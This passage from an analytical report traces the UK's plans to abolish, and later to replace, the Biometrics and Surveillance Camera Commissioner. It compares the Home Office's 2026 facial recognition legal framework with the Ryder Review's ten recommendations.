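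Some of his examples were weaker. One was the police's retention of custody photographs of people who were never convicted, which the High Court had found unlawful in 2012. Police forces told him that their databases could not delete such pictures in bulk. This is a serious failure, but the ICO could in principle act on it, because keeping personal data for longer than necessary is also a data protection matter. The example shows poor enforcement more than a gap in the ICO's remit.

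Sampson called absorption "the wrong answer to the wrong question". If the functions had to move, he preferred that they go to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of covert surveillance and other investigatory powers. His case is harder to dismiss as self-interest because both of his predecessors held the same view and his own proposal would also have ended his job.

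Ryder cited the blog post and called its points "powerful", but did not say which had persuaded him. He shared Sampson's concern about absorption and belief that the subject needs a specialist. He did not adopt Sampson's conclusion, since he was willing to put a commissioner inside the ICO. Recommendation 9 does not discuss the quasi-judicial casework or the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, although these turned out to matter most to the government.

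### From absorption to abolition

The government changed its plan on 17 June 2022, twelve days before Ryder's report came out. In its response to the consultation, it said most respondents supported simplification, though some opposed moving the functions to the ICO. It accepted the argument about casework and said it would consider giving that work to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. On cameras, it promised to remove the "duplication" between the commissioner and the ICO. It was still considering who might take over smaller tasks, such as certifying camera operators, and suggested that the police inspectorate and the College of Policing could do more.

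The response did not explicitly say that the government would abolish the two offices, but the new plan would leave them little to do. The change came too late for Ryder to address. His foreword still describes a plan to put the commissioner within the ICO, so Recommendation 9 responds to a proposal that ministers had already partly dropped. The new plan met one of Sampson's objections, because an experienced judicial body would take the DNA and fingerprint cases, but it moved further from what Ryder wanted, because facial recognition would have no named commissioner.

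Sampson called the decision on casework "sensible", but thought the work was only half done. In *Professor Sampson praises government on a 'decent job'* (2022), he asked who would handle the national security cases, which by then numbered more than 100 a month. He also wanted a single legal definition of biometrics, because in policing the term still covered only DNA and fingerprints.

The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in July 2022, withdrew it, and introduced a revised version in March 2023. Clause 104 of the second bill would have abolished the Biometrics Commissioner. Clause 105 would have abolished the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, along with the government's duty to publish the surveillance camera code. The bill would have moved the biometrics casework to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, but it did not give the surveillance camera work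 to anyone.

In a letter to the MPs examining the bill, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2023) gave an example of what would be lost if his office were abolished. The office had long warned about the security and ethical risks of Chinese-made surveillance cameras. In November 2022 ministers told government departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the makers were subject to China's National Intelligence Law. Sampson believed his office had been "instrumental" in this. His account is not impartial, although he wrote that the security minister had acknowledged the office's work. Neither the ICO nor the Investigatory Powers Commissioner would have had an obvious duty to give these warnings.

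Ministers suggested informally that other bodies, such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, might take over some of the work. Sampson replied that those bodies could hardly say whether they were ready, because nobody had described what their responsibilities would be.

### What the bill would have ended

Sampson commissioned two professors, Pete Fussey and William Webster, to work out what would disappear. They sent Parliament interim findings in May 2023 and completed their report that October. Fussey and Webster (2023), in *Changes to the functions of the BSCC*, compared the bill with the commissioner's existing work and interviewed police leaders, regulators, academics and representatives of camera operators and the surveillance industry. They found that the casework would survive but most other functions would not:

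| Function | Purpose | Under the 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and fingerprint casework | To check police decisions to keep people's records | Moves to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Surveillance camera code | To set principles for police and council cameras | Repealed |
| Annual reports | To tell Parliament how the police use biometrics and cameras | No longer required |
| National strategy | To promote the code and involve the public | No replacement |
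| Certification and self-assessment | To let operators check and demonstrate that they follow the code | No replacement |
| Technical standards, buying guide and training | To help organisations choose and run camera systems | No replacement |

Fussey and Webster also examined the claim of duplication. The government had pointed out that the ICO and the Home Office both had guidance on cameras. But the ICO's guidance was non-statutory and dealt with the data that cameras produce, whereas the Home Office's code was statutory and covered the whole camera system. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had referred to the code as one possible place for clearer rules on facial recognition. The professors also noted that the ICO had asked for more resources to take on the commissioner's functions, which it would be unlikely to need if it were already doing the same work. Many of the other bodies ministers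 had named had little or no record of overseeing surveillance cameras.

Sampson had chosen the two authors, and both had led parts of his national strategy, one of the activities the bill would have ended. They disclosed this and described their analysis as wholly independent. Their list of lost functions is reliable, since anyone can check it against the bill. Their judgement that the work was highly valued is less secure, because many of their interviewees were the kind of specialists who dealt with the office regularly.

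They may also have made the existing system sound stronger than it was, because the commissioner could not enforce the code. In his response to the ICO's draft guidance on biometric data, Sampson wrote that some of the biggest users of public cameras, including transport operators, hospitals, universities and central government, had no specific regulation. Keeping the office would have preserved a source of advice and public scrutiny, but it would not have filled those gaps.

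Fussey and Webster called for the government to keep the camera code, make someone responsible for compliance with it, and consider strengthening the commissioner's role. If ministers insisted on abolishing the office, the professors saw the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office as the next obvious place for its work. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that moving the code there would close most of the gaps. One body would then oversee DNA, fingerprints and facial recognition, which is closer to the consolidated oversight Ryder proposed than anything in the bill.

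In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO still held that data protection law "must remain central" to the governance of biometric technologies. Ryder would have agreed that this law should continue to apply, but he did not think it was enough.

### How the offices survived

Sampson had agreed to stay on while the bill went through Parliament, but he left at the end of October 2023, before it had passed. Tony Eastaugh became interim commissioner that December. In May 2024 the prime minister called a general election, and the bill fell because the House of Lords had not finished considering it.

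The new Labour government's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the Information Commissioner with an Information Commission but did not abolish either of Sampson's former offices. Eastaugh left in August 2024, and both offices were then vacant for more than a year, even though the Protection of Freedoms Act requires the Home Secretary to appoint both commissioners. Police use of live facial recognition grew quickly during that time. In *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics and policing* (2025), Sampson described the plans of 2021 as "diluting an already thin regulatory framework".

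The government eventually appointed Webster, who had spent much of 2023 documenting what would be lost if the office were abolished. He took over with the same limited powers Sampson had held. Parliament had neither abolished the office nor given it the resources and powers that Ryder wanted. The Home Office now plans to create a new oversight body.

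## How the Home Office's planned law compares with the Review

In April 2024 the Conservative government told the House of Lords that a comprehensive legal framework for facial recognition already existed. The Labour government that followed opened a consultation on a new framework on 4 December 2025. When ministers promised legislation on 4 November 2026, the Home Office described the existing requirements as a "vast patchwork system".

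Ryder had also called the law a patchwork, but that does not show that his report influenced the plan. The Home Office's formal response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), does not list the Ryder Review among the sources the department drew on. Those listed include the consultation itself, a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, work with under-represented groups, and meetings with campaigners, academics, police and regulators.

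The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It did not treat them as representative of the public. The survey is a better guide to public opinion because its sample was nationally representative.

People with very different interests wanted a new law. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the current framework gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, also asked for clear and consistent regulation. Like Ryder's witnesses, they agreed much more about the need for a law than about its content.

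### What the Home Office has promised

EconoTimes reports that the government plans to legislate for England and Wales through the Police Reform Bill. As of 17 November 2026, ministers had not put the bill before Parliament, so the details could still change.

The statute would give the police and other public bodies specific powers to use biometric technologies and attach duties to those powers. Police use of facial recognition would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office says means that officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new oversight body would monitor compliance, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Every police force would have to follow a code of practice, which the government would write in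 consultation with this body. Businesses that use facial recognition against crime would get a separate code.

The effect of the "intelligence led" test depends largely on how Parliament words it. A loose version would rule out few deployments, because wanted people could be on almost any busy street in a large city. The Metropolitan Police's policy, which sets specific grounds for each deployment, is arguably stricter.

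A strict version could rule out using facial recognition to stop registered sex offenders, which the Home Office praised in the same announcement. Police did this at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching civil orders or notification requirements. People on the register are not necessarily wanted, so the bill would need a broader test for police to keep doing this.

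It is also unclear how serious a crime would have to be for the police to use facial recognition. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect them to use it over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Her example excludes only trivial cases, and does not settle whether shoplifters can go on a watchlist, which had troubled the Lords. In *Home Office Consultation*, his formal response of February 2026, Webster argued that the law should allow intrusive technologies only for "very serious offences", partly because he thought they would otherwise lose public support.

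### The ten recommendations

The table compares Ryder's recommendations with what had happened by November 2026. "Partly met" means the government has promised some of what he wanted, or someone has done part of it. Parliament has not enacted any of the plan.

| Ryder's recommendation | Position in November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A technologically neutral statute for public bodies and companies | Statute promised for police and other public bodies, separate code for businesses | Partly met |
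| 2. The same safeguards for classification as for identification | Depends on which technologies and activities the bill covers | Not yet known |
| 3. Codes of practice for particular sectors and technologies | One code promised for police and one for businesses | Partly met |
| 4. A binding code on live facial recognition, including private use | Police must follow their code, legal force of the business code unclear | Partly met |
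| 5. Suspension until the statute and code are in force | Police use continues to grow | Not met |
| 6. Existing human rights, equality and data protection duties continue | Depends on how the bill fits with those laws | Not yet known |
| 7 and 8. A national ethics board, with published advice and reasons for rejecting it | No board in the Home Office's announcement, though the bill could create one | Not yet known |
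| 9. A prominent, specialist and properly funded regulator | New oversight body promised, budget unknown | Partly met |
| 10. More research on private companies | Some research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, code promised by the government | Partly met |

The government has accepted Ryder's scheme in outline, with a statute, a binding code and a specialist regulator. It has rejected his proposed suspension and has not yet decided on several of the safeguards he cared about most.

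### Which uses the law would cover

The consultation covered more than technology for identifying people. According to Webster, officials were considering biometric technologies such as face and voice recognition, "inferential" technologies that judge emotions or behaviour, and software that recognises objects such as bags, vehicles and weapons. This scope is wider than that of the existing law on biometric data, but it does not clearly include everything Ryder meant by classification, such as software that sorts faces by ethnicity without identifying anyone or inferring emotions or behaviour.

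JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed a definition that would close this gap. The definition was based on what a tool does, and covered tools that classify or profile people, individually or in groups, as well as tools that identify them. Ryder had wanted much the same.

Webster also wanted to start from activities instead of particular technologies, but his scheme is more restrictive than Ryder's. He would make it an offence to carry out a regulated activity without meeting the legal conditions, as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 does for some kinds of surveillance. Anything the framework did not permit would stay prohibited until Parliament had debated it. Technologies would need a solid scientific basis to qualify, a difficult test for lie detectors like iBorderCtrl. The drawback is that the police might wait a long time for permission to use a new tool that works well. To address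 this, Webster proposed putting the principles in the statute and the list of technologies in secondary legislation, which ministers can revise more easily.

It is also unclear which public bodies the planned law would cover. Webster later welcomed it as extending "across public services, not just law enforcement". EconoTimes describes a narrower law that would cover public bodies only when they use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. On that account, the law would cover a council using facial recognition to look for offenders but probably not a school using it to take lunch payments, whereas Ryder's proposed statute would have covered both.

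The consultation also raised the possibility of police access to images on government databases, which could greatly increase the number of people whose faces the police can search. The Home Office's *Options assessment* includes the question of when such access might be justified, and Webster's response mentions passport and driving licence records. He did not oppose access outright, but wanted it strictly controlled, with the same tests of reliability and proportionality for the databases as for the cameras. He also asked Parliament to legislate on how long the police may keep custody photographs, because these are used for the watchlists. Sampson had complained about the same photographs five years earlier.

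### Checks before and after the cameras go on

Ryder wanted most of the scrutiny to happen before an organisation used a system on the public. The Home Office has promised one such check, independent testing for bias, which responds to a weakness that *Bridges* exposed. The Home Office also announced that it had "independently tested" a new algorithm for searching recorded images and found it highly accurate and unbiased. It did not name the testers in the announcement. Since the department also pays for police facial recognition vans, the results would be more convincing if the new regulator chose the testers and published their findings.

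Testing the software cannot show whether a particular deployment is justified. The strongest power the Home Office has announced is the injunction, which a court would have to grant, normally after a force had already broken the rules. This would still be a large change, because the present commissioner can only advise on cameras.

Webster proposed a middle course, with requirements that depend on risk:

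- For a low-risk activity, an organisation would follow the regulator's code and accept audits.
- For a medium-risk activity, it would also give the regulator evidence that the technology was scientifically valid.
- For a high-risk activity, it would need the regulator's authorisation in advance, and would have to show that it was complying both before and during use.

Webster did not put live facial recognition in a tier, although his description of it as intrusive suggests that he would treat at least some uses as high-risk. The regulator would judge types of technology rather than individual systems, which avoids the workload problem with Ryder's ethics board. However, approving a type of camera does not show whether an officer has put too many people on a watchlist. Webster would rely on inspections for that, including checks that the right officer had authorised the images and that the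 force had deleted them on time.

He also wanted evaluations to continue after a system went live, because weather, lighting and the chosen matching threshold all affect its errors. He warned that forces might otherwise rely on suppliers' own assessments, since independent ones are slow and expensive. If the regulator could not afford to do the work itself, it could license trusted outsiders.

Central purchasing could make this easier. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the government wants a new National Police Service to buy technology for all forces, partly to speed up deployment. All forces could then rely on one thorough evaluation, but a mistake in it would affect the whole country. The committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026 and will examine these proposals.

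The closest thing to Ryder's ethics board in Webster's scheme is an independent advisory panel within the regulator, with members from affected communities. It would advise on how the police adopt technology, but he did not propose referring every planned use to it. If Parliament adopted his scheme, an ethics board that could only advise would matter less, because the regulator would decide whether high-risk technologies were acceptable. Ryder's board would be more valuable if the law did not require advance authorisation, since it would make a force explain itself before using the cameras.

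### Legislating while police use expands

The suspension Ryder recommended would have put safeguards in place before the police got the technology. The government is introducing both at once, and the technology is well ahead of the safeguards. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) cited the government's plans to "ramp up" deployments as a reason the consultation was urgent.

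Liberty welcomed the promise of a law in the King's Speech, the government's formal list of planned legislation, but thought the safeguards should have come before the cameras reached town centres. It asked for clear and consistent rules on police use and "rigorous oversight" by the new body. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter on the minimum human rights protections they wanted in the law, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Without a suspension, campaigners have to argue about the rules for a technology that the police already use widely, and ministers can point to the arrests made using it.

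### The new oversight body

The plan for oversight reverses the policy of 2021 to 2023, when ministers wanted to do without a separate commissioner. The government now intends to "consolidate and expand" existing oversight roles in one independent body. In the consultation it proposed merging the commissioner's offices with the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic work in criminal cases. The merger could combine technical expertise with oversight of police powers, and it resembles the independent option in Recommendation 9. Ryder considered it important to have a single prominent commissioner, but the Home Office has not yet said whether one would lead the body.

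Webster supported the merger, provided the new body kept the functions of both offices. He wanted it to be a "one stop shop" for police and public, with powers to audit, inspect, order improvements and tell an organisation to stop using a dangerous system. If necessary, it should be able to ask a court to enforce that order.

The new body would also take over the DNA and fingerprint casework. Only the Biometrics Commissioner can decide these cases, so a considerable backlog built up while the post was vacant. Webster wanted the law to let deputies act, as it does for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the Information Commissioner. Otherwise, another vacancy could again leave the police and the people whose records they hold waiting for decisions.

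The new body's relationship with the ICO could be harder to settle. The ICO supports responsible police use of facial recognition and welcomed the government's aim of greater clarity but wants data protection law to remain central. Webster wanted the new regulator to have "regulatory primacy" in law enforcement and public safety. In his view, surveillance cameras are more than data processing systems because they embody the state's power to watch its citizens.

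These positions are compatible in principle, since the ICO could keep enforcing data protection law while the new body enforced the code. In practice, many mistakes would concern both. If a force left an innocent person on a watchlist for months, it could break both data protection law and the code, and the person would need to know where to complain. The bill could address this with a procedure for passing complaints between regulators, like the one Ryder suggested.

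Webster responded to the government's plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November. He was "very supportive" of its direction and pleased that the new body would have compliance powers. He had watched recent deployments and seen differences in practice between forces, which he hoped national standards would reduce.

But he listed seven matters that the government had not explained in enough detail. He asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular application was effective and acceptable. He also wanted to know what meaningful oversight would involve, where national standards would come from, how the rules would be enforced against businesses, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

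The first of these is important because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act, so a safeguard that exists only in the code is less secure. The question about resources is just as important, because a regulator with strong powers and few inspectors would depend largely on what the police chose to report. Webster has an interest in the new body's powers and budget because his office will form part of it, but Ryder reached similar conclusions without that interest.

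### Shops and other private users

Ryder called for more research on private companies in Recommendation 10 because he had too little evidence about them, but he still wanted his statute to bind them. These positions are reasonably consistent, because writing a good code for shops or employers requires detailed knowledge of those industries, while imposing a general duty to assess accuracy and risk does not.

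According to *Biometric Technologies*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, a May 2025 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute found the rules for police use of live facial recognition "inadequate" and those for other uses even worse, "leaving their lawfulness in serious question". The Institute recommended a statute with stricter duties for riskier systems, as in the EU's AI Act, and an independent regulator that could issue binding codes. These conclusions are close to Ryder's, but they are not fully independent support for his review, because the Institute had commissioned it and had since campaigned for reform.

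The consultation concentrated on law enforcement, which Webster thought "far too narrow" because the police own very few of the camera systems in public places. Councils run many of them, and the police also obtain footage from shops and household doorbells. If the law controlled only the police, he argued, other organisations could install unreliable or disproportionate systems and pass the results to officers. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, also wanted consistent standards for police and private operators in public spaces. The danger is plausible, particularly for shops that already look for suspected thieves, but Webster was making a prediction and gave no figures for how often this happens now.

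The government has partly accepted this argument by promising a code for businesses. The Home Office says the code will make sure businesses using facial recognition to tackle crime, "including shops", do so responsibly and in a way that complements police work. The code could limit who a chain like Southern Co-op puts on a watchlist, how long they stay there and what the chain shares with the police.

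As described, the code would not cover companies that use biometrics for purposes other than preventing crime, such as employers that track staff by their faces or recruiters that profile job applicants from video interviews. Job applicants, whose profiling worried Ryder, would still have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law.

Even for shops, the code's effect will depend largely on enforcement. The Home Office calls it a "legal code", but has not said whether businesses must comply with it or only have regard to it. It has described the injunction power only in relation to police forces. Private firms can already choose whether to follow the surveillance camera code, so another voluntary code would change little for a shopper whom the software wrongly matched to a thief.
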